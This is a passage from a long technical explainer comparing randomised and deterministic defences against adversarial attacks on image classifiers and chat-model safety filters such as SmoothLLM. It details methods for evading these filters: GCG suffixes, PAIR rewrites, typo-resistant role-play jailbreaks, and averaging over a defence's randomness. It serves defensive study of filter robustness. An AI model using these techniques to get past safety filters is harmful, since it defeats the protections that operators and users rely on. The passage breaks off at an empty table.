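Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that this holds for every randomised classifier with two possible outputs. Let h(x) be the probability that the defender blocks input x. Every threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic rule, "block if h(x) is greater than t". With the two filters, thresholds below 0.5 give the "either" rule and the others give the "both" rule. The randomised classifier's risk is at least the average risk of these rules, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than the randomised classifier's.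 Turning a randomised classifier into a deterministic one in this way is an example of *derandomisation*.

The proof covers only a single attempt. More attempts favour the fixed rule, because an attack that a randomized rule blocked once may succeed when repeated, while a fixed rule will block it again.

A majority vote is the rule with a threshold of 50%. Suppose every version of a message that the attacker can produce has at least a 90% chance of being blocked. A majority vote over the defender's possible random choices always blocks them all, while drawing one choice at random for each attempt would give the attacker up to a 65% chance of getting a version through in ten attempts. But if the attacker finds a version with only a 40% chance of being blocked, the vote always lets it through.

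The vote can't be much worse than the random draw, even on one attempt. Gupta, Suggala and colleagues (2023) note in *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* that with two possible outputs, the vote's risk is at most twice as high, because at least half of the random choices must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. Their adversary changes how much each example counts, but the same reasoning applies to an adversary that alters the examples.

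*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) studied another example, classifiers that add fresh, normally distributed noise to each image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an attacker's change of size d to the image can shift the block probability by at most 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. When d equals σ, the limit is 38 percentage points.

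If such a classifier blocks a forbidden image 99% of the time, it still blocks the image at least 61% of the time after any change of that size. This guarantee applies to a single attempt, but an attacker who finds a change that lowers the rate to 61% has a 99% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. A majority vote over many noisy copies would block the image every time, since 61% is more than half. This method is called randomised smoothing, and Dahiya and colleagues tampered with its noise.

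Voting takes more computation than choosing a filter at random. Running four filters on every message takes four times as much computation as running one, and estimating how likely a chat model is to block a request could take dozens of answers. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's test, the random mixture of four classifiers did almost exactly as well as a deterministic ensemble of four, with a quarter of the computation per image. An operator might therefore choose randomness to save computation, even when a fixed rule would be at least as secure.

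A fixed rule also gives the same input the same label each time, which people want for important decisions, as Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*. They describe a general way to derandomise a classifier without losing its robustness, and in their experiments the derandomised classifier was more robust.

A fixed rule lets an attacker with a copy check in private whether an attack will work. The theorems already allow for this, because they assume the attacker always finds the best possible attack. Real attackers may not find it, and if the fixed rule has only a few rare weaknesses, a copy makes them much easier to find. The theorems don't measure that difference in effort.

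#### More than two outputs

The result about fixed rules fails when a classifier has more than two possible outputs. Suppose a classifier must label pictures of cats, dogs and foxes, and an attacker can blend a picture of any one animal with either of the others. A fixed rule must give each of the three possible blends a single label. If it labels both cat blends "cat", cats are safe, but the attacker can fool it on dogs and foxes. At most one animal can be safe, so the risk is at least two thirds. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two animals in each blend is wrong only half the time.

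Most of the theory had covered only two classes, so *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) used graph theory to study the general case. But a filter that either blocks a message or lets it through has only two outputs, so the multiclass exception doesn't apply to it.

### Why the theorems are compatible

In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues had proved what sounds like the opposite, also for two classes: for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. The main difference is that their attacker is penalised for attacking. In one version, the attacker's score falls by λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each altered input, where a certain success is worth 1. The penalty represents limits such as a maximum number of queries or the risk of detection.

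The defender starts with any classifier, finds the best attack on it, and adds a second classifier that responds as well as possible to that attack. The defender uses the second classifier only occasionally, with a probability smaller than λ.

Suppose the penalty for attacking, λ, is 0.3 and the defender uses the second classifier 20% of the time. An attack that fools only the second classifier has a payoff of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker has no reason to use it. An attack that fools only the first had a payoff of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 before the defender added the second, and now has a payoff of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Adding the second classifier therefore lowers the payoff of the old attack without making any new attack worthwhile.

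Randomness can make an attack work just rarely enough that it isn't worth trying. A deterministic classifier can't do this, because each attack on it either always works or never works. When the attacker loses nothing by trying, λ is zero and the theorem no longer applies. The result from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues covers that case and shows that some deterministic classifier is at least as good as the randomized one. The theorem better fits an attacker who risks a valuable account with each message, and their result better fits one with thousands of disposable accounts.

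The theorems also differ in which deterministic classifiers they allow. In one of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' examples, the only classifiers available separate two classes with a straight line. None has a risk below one third, but choosing between two of them with equal probability gives a risk of one quarter. A fixed rule that combines the two lines can match that, but it is not a straight line, so the example excludes it. If an operator can freely combine filters using "block if either flags it" and "block only if both flag it", randomising between them does not reduce risk further.

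Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture that labelled 55% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag later broke the defence in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, and another team broke it independently.

The two-classifier rule helps explain why the mixture failed. An attacker could always fool the second classifier, so η₂ was 100%. Mixing would have helped only if m was larger than 1 − η₁, the share of inputs on which the first classifier was safe. The mixture also used unequal weights, which can't be the single best choice when attacks carry no penalty.

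### Learning the choice or only the odds

The fair coin works just as well if the operator announces that it is fair, because the attacker needs to know how each toss will land. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, make the same distinction in games where one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. *Pure-strategy simulation* reveals the move the other player will actually make, as a copy at level 5 does, while *mixed-strategy simulation* reveals only the probability of each move, as a copy at level 4 does.

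One of their examples is a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with a probability of one third. An opponent with pure-strategy simulation wins every game, but one with mixed-strategy simulation learns only that each move is equally likely, which doesn't help.

Suppose instead that the robot's owner has three robots, each with one fixed move, and randomly picks one to send. Both kinds of simulation now reveal the move, because the random choice happened before the simulation began. Random bits protect a defender only if they are not in the attacker's copy, so randomly picking a filter does not help an operator if the attacker gets a copy of the system after the filter is installed.

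Hiding the random choice can be a disadvantage when the person running the copy is friendly. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice decides whether to trust Bob's robot with $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, it steals her money. Alice can pay a small fee to simulate the robot first. If the simulation reveals the robot's actual move, both Alice and Bob can do better than they would without simulation.

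If Alice can learn only the odds, Bob is tempted to make the robot cooperate just often enough to keep her trust, about 83% of the time. At that rate Alice breaks even on average and can't recover the fee, so she opts out. Similarly, someone auditing a copy of a randomised defender can measure how often it blocks a dangerous request but can't predict whether it will block the next one.

### Attackers who react to earlier results

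An attacker can also learn from the live system between attempts. Computer scientists have studied this kind of opponent in work on *online algorithms*, which must respond to each request before the next one arrives. A common example manages a computer's cache, a small, fast memory with room for K pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the algorithm must fetch it and remove another.

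*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) compares three kinds of adversary that choose the requests an online algorithm must answer. Each adversary knows the algorithm's rules and must also answer its own requests, so that its performance can be compared with the algorithm's.

| Adversary | What it knows about the algorithm's random choices | When it answers its own requests |
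|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing, because it writes the whole list in advance | At the end, with hindsight |
| Adaptive online | The algorithm's answers so far | Immediately |
| Adaptive offline | The algorithm's answers so far | At the end, with hindsight |

An algorithm's *competitive ratio* is roughly how many times higher its cost can be than the adversary's. Randomness greatly improves this ratio against the oblivious adversary. If the cache holds 100 pages, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 100, but a randomised one can achieve about 5.2. Randomness doesn't help against the adaptive offline adversary, which is the strongest. The team proved that a deterministic algorithm can match any ratio a randomised one achieves against this adversary.

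The proof treats the requests and answers as a game. If the adversary had a strategy that beat every deterministic algorithm, it would also beat any random mixture of them. If the adversary has no such strategy, the algorithm always has at least one safe answer, and an algorithm that always picks a safe answer is deterministic. But the proof doesn't give a general way to find those answers.

The coin toss between filters A and B still helps despite this theorem, which compares an algorithm's performance with what someone could have achieved in hindsight. Even the strongest adversary can't see a random choice before the algorithm makes it, so attack *a* has only a 50% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

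Adaptive adversaries do well when a random choice still matters after they have seen its result. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives an example with two pages and a cache that holds only one. After each miss, the algorithm randomly decides which page to keep. An adaptive adversary sees which page the algorithm kept and requests the other, so every request is a miss. An oblivious adversary has to guess, and its chance of causing ten misses in ten requests is 1 in 1,024.

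That is also the chance that the fair coin blocks ten attacks in a row. The cache's adversary has to guess correctly every time to cause ten misses, but an attacker may need to get past a filter only once.

Some attackers, such as a spammer with ten messages to deliver, need to get through repeatedly. If the operator picks filter A or B at random and keeps it for a week, the spammer can learn from the first message which one is running and needs at most 11 attempts. If the operator tosses a coin for every attempt, the spammer can't use earlier results to predict the next toss and needs 20 attempts on average.

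## Adding fresh randomness to every request

Most of the defences that researchers have tested add fresh randomness by keeping one model and randomly changing each input before it reaches the model. An attacker may know what kinds of changes the defender makes, but not which one will come next.

The design that needs the least computation makes one random change to the input, such as shifting an image or adding noise to it, and runs the model once. *DiffPure*, a slower version, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates pictures by gradually turning noise into an image. This is meant to remove the attacker's alterations along with the noise. Other designs randomly change several copies of the input, run the model once on each, and combine the answers by vote.

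### Voting over noisy images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard version of randomised smoothing, which has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add fresh, normally distributed noise to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Otherwise, abstain.

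On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. A filter should block an input when the system abstains, because an attacker can alter an image to cause an abstention.

With more than two classes, the certified distance is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels under noise of strength σ. No change smaller than R can alter the label. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.05, R is about 0.73. Certifying an image takes far more computation than classifying it because the defender needs a reliable estimate of p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

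The certificates cover only small changes. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel fully bright in one colour, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for changes of size 0.5 was certifiably correct on 49% of images, and the best for size 2 on 19%. These guarantees don't carry over to a chat filter, where an attacker can reword the whole message.

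Like other majority votes, this one uses random draws only as a practical way to estimate the result of a fixed rule, "return the label that is most likely over all possible noise". *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes the same point about random changes to inputs in general.

### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chat models. It focused mainly on GCG, an attack that uses gradients to tune a suffix of odd-looking text and adds it to a harmful request. Randomly changing 10% of the suffix's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

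SmoothLLM exploits this in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each. The defender can insert extra characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one continuous stretch.
2. Have the chat model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as jailbroken or not, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote.

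Each request takes N calls to the chat model, typically 20 or fewer, plus a check of each answer. If most of the answers are jailbroken, step 4 returns a jailbroken answer, even though the judge has flagged it. An operator who trusts the judge could send a refusal instead.

SmoothLLM's vote makes the more common outcome for a single copy even more likely. If the random changes break an attack on 80% of copies, a vote over ten copies stops the attack 99.4% of the time. If the changes break it on only 30% of copies, the vote stops it 15% of the time, half as often as using a single changed copy would.

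Robey and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that an attack fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt at random alters about nine characters in the suffix, so a suffix that fails after five changes would nearly always fail.

They also argue that the attacker does most of the computing, since GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. But the attacker only has to produce the suffix once, while the operator has to run the extra copies on every request, including the harmless ones. A service that handles 80,000 requests a day with N set to 10 makes 720,000 extra model calls a day, about as many as GCG needs to produce nearly three suffixes.

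### How attackers average over the randomness

An attacker at level 4, who has everything except the random bits of the next request, can draw random bits of their own. *Expectation over transformation*, or EOT, uses many such draws to find an input that works for most of them:

1. Run the current input through the copy k times, with new random bits each time.
2. Average the k gradients, or the k scores if there are no gradients.
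3. Change the input in the direction that the average favours.
4. Repeat with new draws, then test the finished input on draws that played no part in the search.

The method works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) writes this as ∇E[f(x + ε)] ≈ E[∇f(x + ε)], where x is the input and ε is the random noise.

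Suppose an attacker is choosing between two versions of a message. Version A passes on 10% of random draws and version B passes on 90%, but on the first draw the attacker tries, A passes and B fails. An attacker who stops after that test will keep A, while one who tests each version on 20 draws will almost certainly keep B. B then has a 90% chance of getting through on the first live attempt, and the attacker doesn't need to predict the draw.

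The extra draws slow the search but don't stop it. A processor that can check 935,000 texts a day with the larger Llama Prompt Guard could still check about 46,750 a day if a randomised version of the filter required 20 draws per text.

Researchers have disagreed about how many draws are enough. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found in a pilot test that the benefit levelled off after about 10. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence for images, found that the attack kept improving beyond that. At the largest changes it tested, going from 5 draws to 20 cut *robust accuracy*, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, by about 19 percentage points, with 6.3 of those lost between 10 and 20 draws. An operator who tests a randomised defence should therefore keep adding draws until the attack stops improving. Even then, according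 to the 2019 paper, a defence can seem insensitive to EOT without resisting it.

### The record against image defences

Early randomised defences looked much stronger than they were, because researchers tested them with attacks that ignored the randomness. One group wrote in 2018 that "Randomization makes the network much more robust to adversarial images". Attackers later overcame that defence by applying the same random transformations while preparing their images.

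Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that this problem was common. According to *Learn2Perturb* (2020), they found that many defences that randomised the input or the network's internal layers had only made the gradients misleading, and that EOT got past them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they have a principled reason to include it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues also found that the randomness in many defences did not help against attackers with full access to the model.

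Some randomised defences have kept a fair amount of accuracy under EOT. *Learn2Perturb* tested three on CIFAR-10 with 80 draws at every step of the attack, and they still classified 48.7% to 53.3% of the attacked images correctly. But one of the three, PNI, also trains its classifier on attacked images, which can make a classifier more robust without any randomness. A better test of the randomness is to remove it and see how much accuracy the defence loses under attack.

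### Lucas and colleagues' fixed-seed tests

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues built a second version of each of three image defences. The second version reset the seed before every prediction, so it always used the same noise.

#### Sending the same image repeatedly

In their first experiment, the team considered someone who keeps submitting the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. They called the advantage of resubmitting the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They used CIFAR-10 test images that nobody had altered to fool the classifier. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, grouped the results into votes of n copies, and calculated how often a vote would be wrong.

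As the number of attempts grew, randomised smoothing became less accurate than its fixed-seed version. This happened for every number of copies tested, including the 100 that Cohen and colleagues used.

Suppose 55% of an image's noisy copies get the right label and the rest all get the same wrong one. A vote of 100 copies is right about 82% of the time. With fresh noise for each vote, ten votes will include at least one mistake 87% of the time. With a fixed seed, all ten votes come out the same, so the chance of a mistake stays at 18%. If 70% of the copies get the right label, a vote of 100 is almost never wrong, and repeating it gains the attacker very little. Attackers therefore gain most from repetition on inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, where they try to put theirs.

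#### Attacking with and without fresh noise

In the second set of experiments, the team used gradients to attack both versions of each of the three defences. One defence, which they called *EBM-Def*, adds noise to the image and then nudges it towards being more typical of the training data. The same model measures how typical the image is and classifies it.

| Defence | Robust accuracy with and without fresh noise |
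|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The same once about five copies vote |
| EBM-Def | Nearly identical |
| DiffPure | 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed seed, 83% with two in alternation |

DiffPure with three alternating seeds did as well as the original. With one fixed seed it kept 67 of the 88 points, so Lucas and colleagues reasonably concluded that most of its robustness came from the denoising. But their broader conclusion, that removing randomness doesn't reduce robustness, fits smoothing and EBM-Def much better than DiffPure.

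Randomised smoothing also loses its certificate when the seed is fixed. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns can look for an image that fails on those patterns, so the vote no longer gives a fair estimate of the average over all noise. In the experiment, knowing the noise made essentially no difference once at least five copies voted. In theory it should still make the defence easier to beat, and a different attack might exploit it better.

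A deterministic defence is easier to test, because an input that defeats it once will defeat it again. Lucas and colleagues relied on this to search small slices of the space around an image point by point. They tested the search on a classifier with a deterministic defence already known to produce misleading gradients. Of the vulnerable images that any of their methods found, the point-by-point search found 95%, while one run of a gradient attack found 63%. On an undefended classifier, the gap was smaller, at 98% to 92%. A large gap suggests that a defence makes weaknesses harder for gradient attacks to find without removing them.

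### What DiffPure's lost accuracy means

DiffPure's fall from 88% to 67% could mean that unpredictable noise protects images, or that the attack coped badly with noise that kept changing.

The result with two seeds suggests that the attack was at least partly to blame. Suppose an attacker ignored one of the two noise patterns and tuned every image to the other. Accuracy would be 67% on the half of requests that used the chosen pattern and at most 100% on the rest, for an average of at most 83.5%. The actual attack left accuracy at 83%, so it did hardly any better than ignoring one pattern would have, even assuming that DiffPure makes no mistakes on requests that use the ignored pattern.

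Later tests also found that DiffPure was weaker than it had first appeared. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace the published estimates on CIFAR-10:

| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original evaluation | 70.64% |
| A later attack with full gradients and EOT | 46.84% |
| A later attack with the randomness controlled | 16.8% |

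These tests used different set-ups from Lucas and colleagues', so we can't use them to work out exactly how much of the 88% was real. But they show that a better attack can remove much of a randomised defence's apparent robustness, even if the attacker doesn't know the next draw.

Some of the remaining gap, from 46.84% down to 16.8%, is probably a real benefit of secrecy. An attacker who doesn't know the noise can't tailor an image to it and has to find one that works for most noise. That is never easier, and for DiffPure it seems to be much harder. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same image with different noise, the resulting changes had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.93 when they used the same noise on slightly different images.

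Yuezhang and Wei nevertheless count this extra robustness as *gradient masking*, which means that weaknesses still exist but the attack can't find them. They distinguish it from bona fide robustness, which remains when the noise is fixed. The right label depends on the attacker. The extra robustness disappears at level 5, but at level 4 it gives real protection on a single attempt, because the attacker can't know which weakness the next draw will expose. However, 46.84% is only the best result from one attack, and someone who can resubmit an image 50 times will do better.

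The real part of DiffPure's protection does not depend on secret randomness. With the noise fixed, DiffPure shrank a cluster of slightly different images from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24, so an attacker's change had less effect on the classifier's input. Surprisingly, it did this while moving the images further from the clean originals. An operator could keep this benefit with a fixed seed, and would then know more accurately how robust the system was.

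### Tests of SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM was designed to defend against GCG, an attack that succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% of those to Llama 2. With scattered replacements and more than six copies of each request, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Using two copies, which takes one more model call than usual, reduced the rates to 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

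SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, which has a language model keep rewriting the request in ordinary language. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. It also made the models somewhat less useful. When SmoothLLM used 20 copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

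Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM changes individual characters, which prevents GCG from calculating gradients through it, so they attacked a stand-in that randomly changed tokens and tried the resulting prompts on SmoothLLM. These did no better than prompts designed for an undefended model. This may be because SmoothLLM is hard to beat, or because attacks on the stand-in transfer poorly. An attacker with a copy of the system could avoid gradients by running each candidate prompt through SmoothLLM several times and keeping the one with the best average score. They could also start from a prompt that still makes sense with a few typos.

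#### Prompts that survive typos

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM against 100 jailbreaks collected from more than 40 public sources. Most were fluent requests that relied on role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. They sent each prompt to six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without SmoothLLM, which made ten copies of the prompt and changed 10% of the characters in each.

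They also tested two defences that try to avoid the damage done by random typos. *Semantic smoothing* votes over seven rewrites, such as paraphrases and summaries. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed it because changing characters gave a poor trade-off between security and normal performance. *Self-denoised smoothing* hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies and asks the model to fill in the gaps. These are the attack success rates:

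| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

SmoothLLM gave no clear protection to any of the six models. Its guarantee requires an attack to fail when a few characters change, but a story about a fictional chemist stays intact when a few letters are replaced. Semantic smoothing has a more basic problem with these prompts, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning that makes the attack work. Self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate on Granite but did not help Phi-4.

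The rise on Phi-4 from 24 successes to 38 is the most striking result, but it needs more evidence. Its p-value is about 0.03, and the audit made 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model without adjusting for their number. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos disrupt the wording the model has learned to refuse. They predict that changing more characters will make the problem worse for models that only narrowly refuse.

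The vote could also explain some of the rise. The test without a defence used one answer per prompt, while SmoothLLM used ten. If Phi-4 complies with a prompt 80% of the time, a vote over ten unchanged copies would come out as jailbroken 97% of the time. The audit didn't test a vote over unchanged copies, so its results don't separate the effect of the typos from that of the vote. The judge might matter as well. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts could make a model complain that the question was a series of unrelated words, and they noted that several judges are known to label such replies as jailbreaks.

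The audit took its prompts from public collections, and the simulated attacker didn't know which defence was in place, so the attacks were not adaptive. Someone with a copy of SmoothLLM could run all 100 prompts through it in private and send only those that usually worked.

### Slowing down attackers who have no copy

The best evidence for random noise concerns attackers at level 1, who can learn only from the live system's answers. Many of them send an input, change it slightly, send it again and compare the two scores to see whether the change helped, and noise makes that comparison unreliable.

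Suppose a small change lowers a filter's score by 0.002, but the defender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. An attacker who tests each version once will see the score fall only 56% of the time, which is little better than a guess. If they test each version 100 times and compare the averages, they will be right 92% of the time, but the comparison will take 200 queries instead of two.

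Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the effectiveness of adding noise to each request depends largely on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's step. Attackers can take larger steps to reduce the noise's effect, but they then estimate the right direction less accurately. The defence needs only one model call per request. On ImageNet, it raised the failure rate of an attack called Bandit from 2% to 53.6% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 74.9% to 73.0%. The team had tuned the attack, including how many answers it averaged, to perform as well as possible against the noise.

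Other attacks were more successful. Square, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps any change that helps, failed on only 10.1% of images in the same test. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with a limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut Square's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%. Averaging doesn't always help when queries are limited, because repeating queries leaves fewer for the search. On ImageNet, it raised the failure rate of an attack called NES from 76.2% to 78.1%. With ten times as many queries, the failure rate fell to 69.1%.

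Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, retested the idea with a limit of 1,000 queries. They compared it with a newer defence that multiplies the model's raw scores by a random number, and with their own deterministic defence, GCD. GCD returns slightly false probabilities that lead the attacker in the wrong direction, but never changes which label comes first. These are some of the success rates on CIFAR-10:

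| Attack and the change it keeps small | No defence | Input noise | Random scaling | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, total change | 82.7% | 11.6% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Square, total change | 87.8% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Square, change to each pixel | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| BruSLe, number of pixels changed | 79.8% | 82.9% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

Input noise was very effective against some attacks and useless against BruSLe. GCD, which uses no randomness, beat input noise every time, so an operator who wants to mislead this kind of attacker doesn't necessarily need fresh random bits. However, GCD distorted the model's probabilities about five times as much as input noise did on ImageNet. The adaptive tests included averaging ten answers, which is a weak test of a deterministic defence because all ten answers are the same.

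A content filter can avoid the problem more simply by not returning scores, although attackers can still learn from its decisions. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains that noise may disrupt attacks that rely on decisions too, because they usually work with inputs very close to the decision boundary, where a little noise often changes the answer.

Fresh randomness does little once the attacker has a copy of the model. Qin and colleagues left out attacks prepared on surrogate models, arguing that outsiders would struggle to get the training data needed to build a good one. That is a poor assumption for a company using a public filter. Its attackers can turn the noise off while they search for an attack, then use EOT to check that the attack still works with the noise on.

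An operator who wants to slow down query attacks also has to be careful about voting. Qin and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing can give the attacker a more accurate estimate of the gradient, because the defender averages out the noise before answering. In the earlier example, if a filter returned the average score of 100 noisy copies, the attacker would no longer need to do that averaging, and the comparison would take two queries again.

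## Keeping a secret key or prompt in the defence

A secret key stays the same across requests, so a repeated message gets the same answer each time. An attacker therefore gains nothing by resending a blocked message, as they could if the defence used fresh randomness for each request.

However, an attacker may learn something about the key from every answer. Suppose an operator builds 1,000 versions of a filter and uses a secret key to pick one permanently. An attacker with copies of all 1,000 finds a message that half of them block, sends it, and discards every version that would have given a different answer. The attacker then repeats this with the remaining versions. After ten messages, only about one version is left, and the attacker can search it for weaknesses privately. If the operator instead picked a version at random for each message, those ten answers would not help the attacker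 predict the next pick.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least 128 answers to work out a key of 128 random bits. How much the answers reveal about a real key depends on how the defence uses it. Some keys are so easy to guess that the attacker needs almost no answers.

### Making the key

Asking a chat model for a random key is a bad idea because its answers can repeat. The security company Irregular tested this in *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026) by asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. It got only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times.

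The passwords look strong, with a mixture of capitals, small letters, digits and symbols. Several strength calculators gave one of them about 100 bits of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is on average. If each possible outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A character picked uniformly at random from 70 possibilities has 6.13 bits, so a random password of 16 characters has 98. Irregular counted how often Claude used each character in each position of its passwords and estimated only 2.08 bits for the first character and 27 for the whole password. Even 27 is probably too high, because it treats the positions as independent, and a password that starts like Claude's most common one often continues like it.

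An average can also hide one very likely outcome. *Min-entropy* considers only the most likely one:

H_min = −log₂(p_max)

Claude's most common password made up 18 of the 50 it generated, or 36%, so the min-entropy is −log₂(0.36), about 1.5 bits. The sample is small, but the 95% Wilson interval for that share is 24% to 50%, which still gives a min-entropy of only 1 to 2 bits. An attacker who guessed that password first would be right about a third of the time.

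Min-entropy measures a key's strength better than Shannon entropy does, because attackers try the most likely values first. If a faulty program returns all zeros half the time and 128 random bits otherwise, its output has about 65 bits of Shannon entropy but only 1 bit of min-entropy.

Raising the temperature didn't help much. At 1, the highest setting Claude allows, the most common password still appeared twice in ten runs. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets in public code, extended the test to 40 models with 200 passwords each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but their passwords shared long fragments, so being unique didn't make them secure. Irregular used the probabilities returned by OpenAI's interface to estimate that a 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits of entropy.

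An operator can end up with a key written by a language model without asking for one. Coding agents often need passwords while setting up software, and Irregular found that some wrote them directly instead of running a secure generator. Changing "generate a password" to "suggest a password" was enough to make Claude Code do this. GitGuardian classified about 28,000 of 34 million passwords found on GitHub, or under 0.1%, as written by language models. The company doesn't consider the problem widespread, but these passwords included encryption keys and application security keys.

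A secret key should come from the operating system's secure generator. An agent may run that generator, but the model shouldn't make up the key itself, because an attacker can send the same model the same request thousands of times and rank the answers. An attacker who doesn't know the exact request can try several likely ones.

### Scrambling images with a key

Researchers have tested keys in most detail on image classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* used a key to shuffle the 784 pixels of each small greyscale image. The team trained the classifier on images shuffled the same way, so it could still recognise them.

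The attacker knew everything about the system except the key, but couldn't see the shuffled image. The defence depends on keeping that image hidden. Someone who could see the shuffled versions of two chosen images could work out the entire shuffle by giving each pixel a different pair of grey levels across the two images, since there are 65,536 possible pairs. The paper acknowledges that an attacker with this access could easily discover the key.

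On handwritten digits, the shuffle reduced the error rate under attack from 92–100% to 9–18%. On pictures of clothing, it reduced the rate from 61–100% to 12–28%. It also raised the error rate on unaltered images, from 1% to as much as 3% for digits and from 7.5% to 11.5% for clothing in one of the two networks. The team didn't test attacks that used a guessed, estimated or revealed key. Standard attacks did badly, but that is weaker evidence for the defence than the failure of an attack designed for the shuffle would be.

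Shuffling a whole image destroys the shapes in it, and this matters more for complicated pictures. In a later test on CIFAR-10, the method reached only 65% accuracy without any attack, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, instead divided each image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffled the 48 colour values within each block, using the same shuffle throughout. Their attacker had everything except the key, including the trained weights, which is level 3. Accuracy was 91.55% without an attack and 89.66% against an attacker who guessed a key at random. When the attacker could change each pixel four times as much, accuracy under attack fell to 61.60%.

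*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* compared this shuffle with two other transformations. Bit Flipping inverts half of the values in each block, so that light becomes dark, and the key determines which half. FFX Encryption replaces half of the values with encrypted ones, using a separate password as well as the key. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

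| Transformation | Accuracy without attack | Possible keys | Attack success with the best random guess | Attack success with an estimated key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
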